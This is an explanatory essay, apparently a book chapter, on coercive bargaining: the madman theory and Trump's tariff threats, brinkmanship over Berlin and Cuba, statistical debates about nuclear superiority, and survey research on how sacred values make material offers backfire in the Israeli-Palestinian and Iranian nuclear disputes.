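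Four cases can't establish the theory, and McManus presents them only as a plausibility test. Only Hitler's case supports the most important prediction, that an extreme aim limited to one issue does best. Military power could also explain the pattern. Hitler and Khrushchev could have done terrible damage to their opponents, while Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. McManus replies that fear of Saddam becoming stronger was a reason for attacking him, and that Washington might have overlooked a few provocations from either man if those acts hadn't seemed part of a larger madness.

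### An advantage abroad and a cost at home

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) is more favorable to the madman theory. It reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. Perceived madness also significantly hurt the leader at home, which Schwartz thinks could cancel some of the benefit.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between Schwartz's and McManus's findings. In a survey experiment, a researcher can keep the crisis the same and change only how mad the leader appears. Real leaders whom journalists call mad usually have other problems, such as old wars, sanctions and many enemies, and McManus can adjust only for the ones she can measure. Her crisis data also begin only after someone has threatened or used military force. If neighbors quietly give a seemingly mad leader what he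 wants before then, the 759 disputes leave out his biggest successes.

On the other hand, someone answering survey questions about an imaginary crisis has much less reason to worry about the next demand than a government that gives up a province. Surveys may therefore understate the assurance problem and make madness look more useful than it is. The two sets of findings differ less than they first appear to, since Schwartz finds only a limited advantage and McManus finds that slight madness can help weaker countries.

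Political damage at home matters most for leaders who face elections. All four of McManus's madmen were dictators, but Nixon had to plan his ultimatum around protest marches, and his defense secretary predicted a "devastating" public reaction if American casualties rose. Foreign governments can read about such opposition in the newspapers, and public opposition to carrying out a threat makes the threat less believable. In Putnam's two-level games, a hostile public can strengthen a leader's bargaining position because it objects to concessions instead.

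### What Trump demanded and what he got

Donald Trump has been unusually open about using this strategy. McManus quotes him saying in 2016 that "we need unpredictability" in foreign policy. In 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong Un's problem. McManus thought Trump's reputation could help him press countries such as Iran and North Korea, provided he showed he could behave rationally toward governments that made concessions. She also advised him to stop praising the madman theory in public, because the strategy only works on people who think the madness is real.

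In February 2019 Trump said that people had called his approach to North Korea crazy, and he took credit for bringing Kim to the negotiating table. But a leader who agrees to negotiate may still not agree to terms, and the two leaders' summit in Hanoi later that month ended without an agreement.

Trump's trade threats have produced more. In July 2025 he threatened a 30% tariff on goods from the European Union, and about two weeks later he agreed to 15% on most of them. Although he backed down to half of what he had announced, he still gained a good deal compared with the previous terms. The 15% rate was much higher than most European exporters had faced before that year, and the EU agreed to cut its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

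Trump's reputation for madness may have had little to do with European governments' decision to settle. Ordinary negotiators also open with extreme demands and then make large concessions, and the governments had other reasons to settle, including their dependence on American military protection. In January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries to try to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days after announcing a framework for further talks. Six of the eight belonged to the EU, which had made its trade deal with him only six months earlier. The threat gave any government considering his next demand new reason to question how long an agreement with him would last.

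## Did Cold War brinkmanship win concessions?

A leader can make a nuclear threat believable without seeming mad by starting something that neither side fully controls, such as a blockade or a military alert, which could lead to war even though nobody wants it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first is usually called brinkmanship.

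An article on History News Network illustrates brinkmanship with two people tied together on a cliff. One will win a large prize as soon as the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and the other may well believe a threat to risk slipping. Whoever will accept more of that risk wins.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who model the Cuban missile crisis as brinkmanship, explain why a strategist should make the smallest threat that will work. A successful threat never has to be carried out, but threats can fail, and the threatened action can happen by mistake. Because a nuclear war cannot be made small, a leader can instead threaten a small chance of one.

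### How much risk is worth running?

Suppose two governments are in a standoff. Let W be the value one of them places on winning, C the value of conceding and D the value of disaster. (In the border example, W stood for the loss from war.) If this government stands firm, there is a chance r of disaster, and otherwise the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r) × W + r × D on average. That is better than conceding as long as

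r < (W − C) ÷ (W − D)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster the government would accept before giving in. If winning is worth 1, conceding 0 and disaster −9, the critical risk is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Here is the critical risk for four governments that all value winning at 1.

| | Conceding | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government | 0 | −9 | 10% |
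| Minds disaster less | 0 | −4 | 20% |
| Would suffer badly by conceding | −5 | −9 | 60% |
| Gets something in return for conceding | 0.5 | −9 | 5% |

A government that minds disaster less can outlast an ordinary one, because it will still stand firm when the risk of disaster passes 10%. If both know this, the ordinary government should give in at once, and neither runs any risk. But when two governments that mind disaster less confront each other, the risk may reach 20% before either gives way. Even the winner then gains nothing on average, since an 80% chance of gaining 1 only balances a 20% chance of losing 4, and the loser does worse because it runs the same risk for no prize.

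A weak government can outlast a strong one if conceding would hurt it badly enough. A regime that expects to fall if it backs down may accept a 60% risk of war. But a government that gets half the value of the prize for conceding will give in at a 5% risk instead of 10%. Offering the other side something can therefore halve the risk needed to make it concede.

The formula favors toughness by assuming that the other side will give way if disaster doesn't strike. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, and the ordinary government must concede if it doesn't, that government's critical risk falls to about 5%.

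It also treats the danger as a single gamble, although real crises escalate in steps. A 1% risk of disaster looks acceptable to a government that would accept 10%, but 20 such steps carry a combined risk of 18%. After surviving 19 steps, the government may have as much reason to take the next as it had to take the first.

### Berlin, 1958–61

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their forces from West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. If they refused, he would sign a treaty giving East Germany control over the routes into the city. The Western powers would then have to accept East German terms or force their way through and risk a war.

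Political scientists call this kind of demand compellence, a threat meant to make another party change what it is doing, while deterrence is a threat meant to stop it from acting. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) searched the record since 1945 for compellent threats to use nuclear weapons and included Berlin twice. The Soviet Union carried out at least 20 nuclear tests in the autumn of 1958 and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. When Khrushchev renewed his demand in 1961, it carried out about 50 more tests. In words, though, he threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first.

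Khrushchev kept undermining his own threat. He softened his demands, extended and eventually dropped his deadlines, and never signed the treaty. Each postponed deadline was evidence that his critical risk was low. American officials decided he was unlikely to carry out the threat, and Western troops stayed in Berlin.

Khrushchev did make some gains. After the first crisis, he was invited to tour the United States in 1959. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped the flood of refugees to the West. That solved his most urgent problem, though it wasn't what he had demanded. Downes and Glaser also mention a theory that Soviet pressure over Berlin kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they say that authoritative histories give it little support.

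The most dangerous moment came in October 1961, after the wall went up, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other across Checkpoint Charlie for about 16 hours. The two sides were disputing whether East German guards could check American officials' papers. A nervous gunner could have started a battle that neither government wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged a withdrawal through a private channel, and the two sides took turns pulling back their tanks.

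### Cuba, 1962

The next year Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Drawing on histories by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Downes and Glaser say he thought he could get them working before the Americans noticed, so he didn't expect to face a nuclear threat. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October.

On October 22 Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and remove all offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision. He announced a naval blockade, and the military prepared to invade. He also put American forces on a higher nuclear alert, and two days later the nuclear forces moved to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level.

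Khrushchev was defiant at first, but by the morning of October 25 he had decided that he couldn't keep the missiles without a war, and that such a war would become nuclear. News of the DEFCON 2 alert hadn't yet reached Moscow, so the alert can't explain this decision. He mainly feared an invasion.

Khrushchev then asked for less when the danger seemed greater, roughly as the critical-risk formula predicts. When he heard about the alert, he wrote to Kennedy asking only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack came, he sent a second letter that also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

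Kennedy was frightened too. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but he believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war whose damage would far outweigh anything at stake there. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even.

Those odds are hard to reconcile with the formula. If conceding was worth 0 and winning 1, a one-in-three risk of war made sense only if war was worth no less than −2. If war was worth −99, the same risk made sense only if conceding was worth about −32 or less. Kennedy may have thought that retreating would be that disastrous, or he may not have believed the odds were so high when he made his decisions. Dixit and colleagues put numbers into their model and also conclude that the crisis came very close to the brink.

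Neither leader controlled all of this risk. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Near Cuba, the US Navy was trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By some accounts, its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. American planners didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

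RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of war that nobody decided to start. The events of October 27 support that assumption but also expose a flaw in the strategy, because a danger can push leaders to settle only if they know about it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening aboard B-59, so the incident raised the risk of war without giving either a bargaining advantage.

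### The secret half of the bargain

On the evening of October 27, the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months if the Soviet Union kept the arrangement secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would remove his missiles from Cuba. The public learned about the promise not to invade Cuba but not about the agreement to remove the Jupiters, which were gone by the following April.

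The crisis therefore looked like a victory for firmness. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published after his death, didn't describe the Jupiters as part of a deal. Sorensen, who had edited it, admitted in 1989 that the original diary explicitly described the trade and that he had changed it. For years, anyone who studied the crisis to learn how to handle an opponent relied on an account that left out one of the main American concessions.

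Secrecy limited the political damage of the trade for Kennedy. An open trade might have convinced Turkey and other allies that he would bargain away their defenses under pressure, and it would have given his opponents at home an easy way to attack him. Khrushchev got something he wanted but couldn't publicly claim credit for it.

Kennedy may have conceded more than he had to, since Khrushchev had been ready on October 25 to settle for less. But Khrushchev demanded more when an invasion seemed less likely, and Kennedy could not know how long the earlier terms would have been available or what might go wrong while he held out for them. Downes and Glaser conclude that fear of nuclear war compelled both leaders to make concessions.

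### Two datasets, two answers

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of nuclear coercion that reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a war, so it will run greater risks and win more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that targets have little reason to believe nuclear threats, because the weapons are no good for seizing territory and using them would do the coercing state more harm than most disputes justify. Sechser and Fuhrmann developed this argument further in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

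| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 | 210 episodes in which states backed demands with threats of force, 1918–2001 |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenals and smaller ones | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons |
| What counts as winning | The state achieved its goals in the crisis | The target met every demand, and the challenger used no force |
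| Main finding | States with larger arsenals won more often | Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, and others 32% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for military power, the issues at stake and other differences, the predicted success rate for threats was 29% when the challenger had nuclear weapons and 41% when it did not, a gap that could be due to chance. The results were similar when they also counted as successes threats that won only some of the challenger's demands or led to fighting with fewer than 100 deaths. Nuclear-armed challengers were hardly more likely than others to mobilize or make a show of force (78%, compared with 74%). If nuclear weapons had made them more willing to take risks, this difference should have been larger.

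The two studies disagree partly because they define winning differently. The crisis data Kroenig used don't separate victories won by threats from those won by fighting, so the 1991 Gulf War counts as an American success. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the ultimatum before the war as a failure because Iraq ignored it. They count the Cuban missile crisis as a success because Khrushchev met Kennedy's demand without a war. They don't consider what the challenger gave in return, so Kennedy's agreement to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey doesn't change that result.

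Some of the successes on their list are also doubtful. Two of the ten successes by nuclear-armed challengers are Soviet demands in 1956 that Britain and France withdraw from the Suez Canal. Downes and Glaser count that threat as a failure, because it didn't worry British leaders much and nearly all historians think American economic pressure made them stop. Berlin doesn't appear among the successes or the failures.

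In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) criticized how Kroenig counted the 1961 Berlin crisis. According to the crisis data, the Soviet Union prevailed even though the United States had more nuclear weapons, which should count against Kroenig's theory that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. But he paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France and counted each pair once from each side, which produced four observations that supported the theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann included the American arsenal on its allies' side, the advantage of superiority disappeared.

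They also objected to Kroenig's counting the 1964 Congo crisis as an American victory over the Soviet Union. American planes had carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union had complained, but the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

Kroenig thought there must be something wrong with a dataset in which neither military strength nor the issues at stake predicted who won. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that his own study had found the same thing.

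### What became of the superiority result

Kroenig's finding was also statistically fragile. He divided 20 crises into 26 pairs of states and entered each pair twice, giving 52 observations. He tried to adjust for this, but *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) found an error in how he grouped them. He had reported about a 0.3% probability of seeing a pattern this strong if nuclear superiority made no difference. Correcting the error raised that probability to about 4%, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to 7%, above the usual 5% limit. States that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack won more consistently, but Higgins and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

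Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin later studied how large a nuclear advantage has to be before it matters, in work described in Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023). They tried every possible cutoff for superiority instead of counting any state with one extra warhead as superior. With the lowest cutoff, superiority seemed to help. The benefit disappeared in crises where one side had at least twice as many weapons. Where one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82% of the time. A state with at least 50 times as many always failed, with one arguable exception over Berlin. The most extreme figures must rest on few crises, but the pattern is the opposite of what Kroenig's theory predicts.

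Kroenig developed the theory in a later book, where he measured superiority partly by how many people each side could kill. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser argued that this doesn't overcome the long-standing argument that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. The critical-risk formula supports Glaser. If a war is worth −100 to one government and −90 to the other, and conceding is worth 0 to both, their critical risks are about 1.0% and 1.1%. Neither government can estimate the other's critical risk, or the actual risk of war, nearly that precisely.

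Governments don't agree on which side has the nuclear advantage. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, used American and Soviet archives and interviews to show that leaders judged the nuclear balance inconsistently and often with poor information. He also reran two prominent studies and found that their results depended on how he measured the balance.

Other critics doubt that all these crises belong in one dataset. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that superiority and shows of resolve matter more in some kinds of crisis than in others, which would explain why researchers get different answers from different samples. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* goes further, arguing that the outcomes depended on particular people and accidents. It says that in at least one crisis, only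 one person's judgment prevented nuclear war.

### The threats nobody needed to make

Like McManus's data on military disputes, these datasets leave out states that gave way before a crisis began. Suppose a nuclear power has disputes with 100 weaker states. Sixty of them expect to lose and give way before it makes a threat. It threatens the other 40, and 12 concede. A researcher who counts only threats finds a 30% success rate, although the nuclear power got its way in 72 of the 100 disputes. This selection effect arises because the researcher sees only the states that had a reason to resist.

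In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin explain their results by selection. A state with far fewer weapons risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will usually give in before a crisis starts unless backing down would also threaten its existence. The weak states left in the data are therefore like the government with a 60% critical risk, and much harder to frighten than weak states in general.

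Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. A cautious leader won't threaten an opponent who is sure to refuse, so the record omits some threats that would have failed.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed challengers had picked the hardest disputes. These challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51%, compared with 72%). Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no nuclear advantage when they used a statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed. Both checks are useful, but the first measures the stakes only crudely, because a dispute over policy can matter more than one over territory.

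Downes and Glaser doubt that many states have quietly given way to avoid a nuclear threat. Any concession important enough to prompt such a threat would probably be easy to see, and they know of no examples. The weaker state also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the state can usually still concede. Their argument covers only explicit or implied nuclear threats, so it doesn't rule out the many small ways a government could avoid angering a nuclear power without leaving a trace.

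Their main contribution is to separate the threats that targets saw coming from those that surprised them. A state that stays in a crisis despite an obvious nuclear danger has already taken the other side's arsenal into account, so the size of that arsenal shouldn't predict who gives way. Events during the crisis matter more, especially the risks each side shows it will take. A surprised target hasn't had the chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should be more helpful to the state making the threat.

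They find only ten nuclear compellent threats, of which three were plausible successes. By their classification, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the six that targets could have expected. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive. It also depends partly on how they classify Cuba, where the crisis began with a surprise but the outcome depended on signals sent later. Downes and Glaser (2026) present the same theory in its published form in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

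Nuclear-armed states can also threaten a limited conventional attack, but *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that such threats should rarely work against a nuclear rival. The attacker has to use enough force to win but not so much that the other side resorts to nuclear weapons, and restraint makes winning harder. The target can make this balance harder to strike by adopting a nuclear posture that lowers the threshold for escalation.

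None of the three successes clearly shows a threat winning a concession. Japan surrendered in August 1945 after two atomic bombings and President Truman's threat of more, but the Soviet Union had also just invaded Manchuria, and historians still argue about which mattered more. In Cuba, the United States made concessions of its own. The third success came in the Soviet Union's 1969 border conflict with China. In June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, with no apparent effect. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China. Chinese leaders heard about this, feared an imminent attack and agreed to resume border talks, but they refused to make any concessions once the talks began.

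## What happens when one side treats an issue as sacred?

The critical-risk formula for brinkmanship assumes that a government can say how bad conceding would be compared with war. In the house sale, even the seller who loves her childhood home will part with it for $430,000. Some people refuse to make such trade-offs on certain issues. An Israeli settler may believe that no benefit could justify giving up land in the West Bank, and a Palestinian refugee may feel the same way about the right to return to a family home in Israel. Such people may take a more generous offer as an insult.

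*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community forbids comparing with ordinary goods, let alone trading for them. Such values can be religious or secular, and the paper's examples include faith in God, racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual freedom. According to the paper, the definition covers what people say about a value, and their actual choices may show that they would trade it.

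### Trades that people refuse to consider

A routine trade exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for housecleaning. A taboo trade exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as a vote for money. A tragic trade gives up one sacred thing for another, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups to judge routine trades and taboo ones, which included buying votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Outrage averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale for the taboo trades and 2.7 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded either kind, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

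In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on better equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he agonized over it. The table shows how outraged they were, again on a seven-point scale.

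| | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a life: chose Johnny | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Money or a life: chose the hospital's other needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| One life or another (average for both choices) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

In one experiment, people judged a hospital director who had to decide whether to save a sick boy named Johnny. They admired him for thinking at length when the alternative was saving another child, but resented it when the alternative was saving the hospital money. Even if he chose Johnny over the money, they were more outraged when he had taken a long time to decide. A negotiator who spends a week studying a lucrative offer for sacred land might likewise anger people at home, even after turning it down.

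Thinking about a taboo trade can also strengthen people's commitment. Liberal and conservative students who had just read the list of taboo trades were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights than those asked before reading it (about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.4). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the list made them feel morally contaminated or alerted them to a political threat.

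### Six peace deals

These were mostly students judging imaginary cases in which they had no stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues put similar questions to people living in a conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

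All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. The researchers classed them as "moral absolutists" if they also said no benefit to their people, however great, could justify a compromise. By that test, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54% of the students about both Jerusalem and the right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

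The researchers wrote two peace deals for each group, all leading to a Jewish state and a Palestinian state, and randomly gave each participant one of three versions. The first version, the taboo deal, asked for a painful compromise in exchange for peace. The second added a material benefit. The third replaced that benefit with a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up or recognized something that involved its own sacred values.

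| Who responded | Compromise in all three versions | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognizes the right of return as historically legitimate but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
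| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for all the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
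| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees may settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return |

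Participants then reported their anger and disgust at the deal and how much they thought their side would support violence to oppose it. The researchers also asked refugees whether they would feel joy if they heard about a suicide attack.

The material benefit made participants who weren't absolutists less hostile, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Researchers call this the backfire effect. It appeared in all three groups and didn't depend on cash, since settlers reacted the same way to the promise of a life free of war and terrorism. Ginges and colleagues show the size of the effect only in charts, but the difference between absolutists and others was consistent.

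Absolutists responded much better to symbolic concessions. Compared with the plain taboo deal, these concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 48%, the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by 75%, and the odds of joy at a suicide attack among refugees by 48%. If 20% of each group would have reacted that way to the plain deal, adding a symbolic concession would lower the share to about 11% of students, 6% of settlers and 11% of refugees.

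The evidence on violence is weaker than the evidence on anger. Anger fell in all three groups, but the researchers report a fall in support for violence only among settlers and refugees. The fall in the settlers' average narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and is easier to pass.

The participants seem to have valued the symbolic concessions because the other side was also giving up something it held sacred. Practical reassurance is another possible explanation, since a settler could reasonably worry that Palestinians would sign a deal and revive the right of return later, and a promise to drop the claim would ease that worry. But participants who read about a symbolic concession were no more confident than the others that the deal would succeed peacefully.

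These results suggest that when an absolutist won't agree on one issue, offering something valuable on another could make agreement less likely. This contradicts some standard bargaining advice, which is to make such an offer, as the house buyer might by letting the seller stay until June.

### Nuclear energy in Iran

An issue can become sacred in far less than the thousands of years that Jerusalem has been holy. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues surveyed 1,997 Iranians online for *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), asking 1,418 about nuclear energy and the rest about nuclear weapons. Of those asked about energy, 14% said Iran shouldn't stop developing it no matter how great the benefits of stopping, and 13% of the others said the same about weapons.

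Participants then considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programs. Some read that the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and others read that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Among participants who considered nuclear energy sacred, these additions lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger that participants expected from other Iranians. The effects of the payment and the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers analyzed the two together.

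The sanctions matter here because threats are part of a hardline posture, and the earlier studies had tested only rewards. A threat that stiffens its targets' resistance is worse than no threat. But neither the threat nor the money changed the views of the other 86%, so neither won anyone over in this survey.

The researchers asked participants if the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, to check whether people had simply suspected a trick. Taking the answers into account didn't change the results.

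For nuclear weapons, neither the money nor the sanctions had any detectable effect, even on people who held the weapons sacred. Dehghani and colleagues think that Iranians linked nuclear energy more closely than weapons to national sovereignty and religious duty. But the contrast may be partly chance, because only 75 people held weapons sacred, and the difference between energy and weapons wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared the two experiments directly. The weapons result does at least show that someone can call an issue non-negotiable without reacting to money as the theory predicts.

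The sample was 83% male and highly educated, so the percentages may not apply to all of Iran. People who considered nuclear energy or weapons sacred tended to be more religious and to feel closer to the regime. They were also more common inside Iran (15%) than abroad (10%). Iran's leaders had defended the program in sacred language for years, which may have persuaded some people, but people who already saw it as sacred may also have been more inclined to support the regime.

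### Pressure from friends and enemies

Public opinion might move absolutists even if money doesn't. In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013) asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, including control over the borders and airspace of a future Palestinian state. Before the ranking, some participants answered a question about how strongly other Palestinians supported that control, some about how strongly Israelis opposed it, and some about the conflict in general.

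People who held the issue sacred ranked it roughly 0.9 places below their average for the other values, whether they had been asked a general question, told of Palestinian support or told of Israeli opposition. Those who didn't hold it sacred ranked it 1.9 places below average after the general question, 1.0 after hearing of Palestinian support and 0.6 after hearing of Israeli opposition. Opposition from the enemy therefore made the issue more important to this second group.

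This is weaker evidence of resistance to social pressure than it looks. Because 84% of participants held the issue sacred, each group contained only about 40 people who didn't. Those people also ranked border control higher after reminders about a different issue, the right of return, so they may have been reacting to any mention of the dispute. And nobody tested pressure to give the value up, which is the kind a negotiator would want to apply.

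In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019), about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values, then learned that their peers were less willing. They lowered their own ratings by about as much for sacred values as for others. People who won't abandon a sacred value may still let their peers influence how much they will sacrifice for it.

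Sheikh and colleagues also asked 555 young Palestinians to imagine an Israeli invasion and offered them an honorable way out, either making the pilgrimage to Mecca or training overseas and returning to serve their country. The table compares those who held all three of the study's main issues sacred (Jerusalem, the right of return and recognition of Israel) with the rest.

| | All three issues sacred | Two or fewer sacred |
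|---|---|---|
| Would refuse to leave for the pilgrimage | 75% | 61% |
| Would refuse to leave for training | 65% | 56% |

Most people in both groups said they would stay, so the sacred values account for a fairly modest difference. Bargainers also have more reason to hold out if they think victory is close. Of those who held the right of return sacred, 17% thought Palestinians would never return to their former lands, compared with 26% of the others. Those who did expect a return thought it was about 16 years away on average if they held the right sacred and 21 years if they didn't, though that gap could be due to chance.

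### Later tests of the backfire effect

Sheikh and colleagues list other studies that found the backfire effect, over Islamic law in Indonesia and over Kashmir and a disputed mosque site in India. An earlier study of 75 Iranians also found it, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, so the effect isn't peculiar to Israelis and Palestinians. But the same small circle of researchers, including Ginges, Atran and Medin, ran these studies with various colleagues, often using similar questions. That makes the studies a weaker test than a replication by a team with no stake in the theory.

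Research published since the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza supports both a gloomier and a more hopeful view. *What Sustains Wars* (2025), a review of research on the will to fight, warns that trying to buy off committed adversaries could backfire. In one study it describes, jihadists in 35 Spanish prisons reported feeling as closely bound to their religion as when they were sentenced, almost five years earlier on average. Gang members reported feeling less bound to their own main value, honor, than they once had.

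*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) gives more reason for hope. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each public valued 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people.

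That last item is surprising, because recognition of a Jewish right to Israel was one of the compromises that provoked Palestinian absolutists in 2007. But both findings can be true, since a public can prefer a whole package on average while a large minority finds one part of it intolerable. That minority may be the most willing to fight over it.

### From outrage to terms

Almost all of this research measures anger, approval or stated support for violence. The participants in these surveys didn't negotiate anything, so their answers can't show whether people with sacred values get better terms than people without them, or whether they get an offer at all.

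Public anger could affect the terms indirectly. Ginges and colleagues point out that a few percentage points of popularity can decide an election. In 2006 Hamas won 44% of the Palestinian vote to 41% for its rival Fatah, and took 57% of the seats. As in Putnam's two-level games, angry voters could help a leader get better terms, or they could make it impossible to find a deal that both publics would accept. The surveys suggest how a material offer might shrink the set of acceptable deals, but they don't show who would gain from that.

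Researchers in business schools have paid more attention to outcomes. In *Contextualizing ideologically-cased negotiations* (2002), Wade-Benzoni, Hoffman and colleagues argued that ordinary negotiation theory doesn't fully explain why ideological disputes so often fail to settle. They thought researchers should also consider the parties' values and the institutions around them, and used environmental disputes as their example. The article was theoretical, but several of these researchers later helped run an experiment on the subject.

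In that experiment, 212 graduate business students negotiated over a forest (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, 2009). One student in each pair represented a lumber company that had bought the right to harvest four groves of sugar pines. The other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. Each pair had to agree on how many groves the company would cut, how it would cut them, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor for the tribe.

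Before negotiating, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while others wrote an ordinary plan. The researchers also varied the strength of the outside option, which for both sides was going to court. In pairs with a strong outside option, both students believed they had a 25% chance of losing the case. In pairs with a weak one, both believed the chance was 75%.

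| | Strong options, wrote about principles | Strong options, wrote a plan | Weak options, wrote about principles | Weak options, wrote a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impasse rate | 21% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Joint outcome | 5.20 | 5.57 | 5.48 | 5.10 |
| Average individual outcome | 2.61 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.55 |

The researchers converted both sides' results to a common scale from 0 to 4.8 per person and scored an impasse at the value of the outside option. The focus on principles led to more impasses and a lower joint outcome when outside options were strong, but made no reliable difference when they were weak. It did not significantly change individual results in either case, though the average was slightly lower when outside options were strong.

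These results show no sign that treating an issue as sacred wins better terms. Most of the lost value came from failed talks. Two strong outside options were together worth 4.0 on this scale, while completed deals averaged about 5.5 after the essay on principles and 5.6 after the plan.

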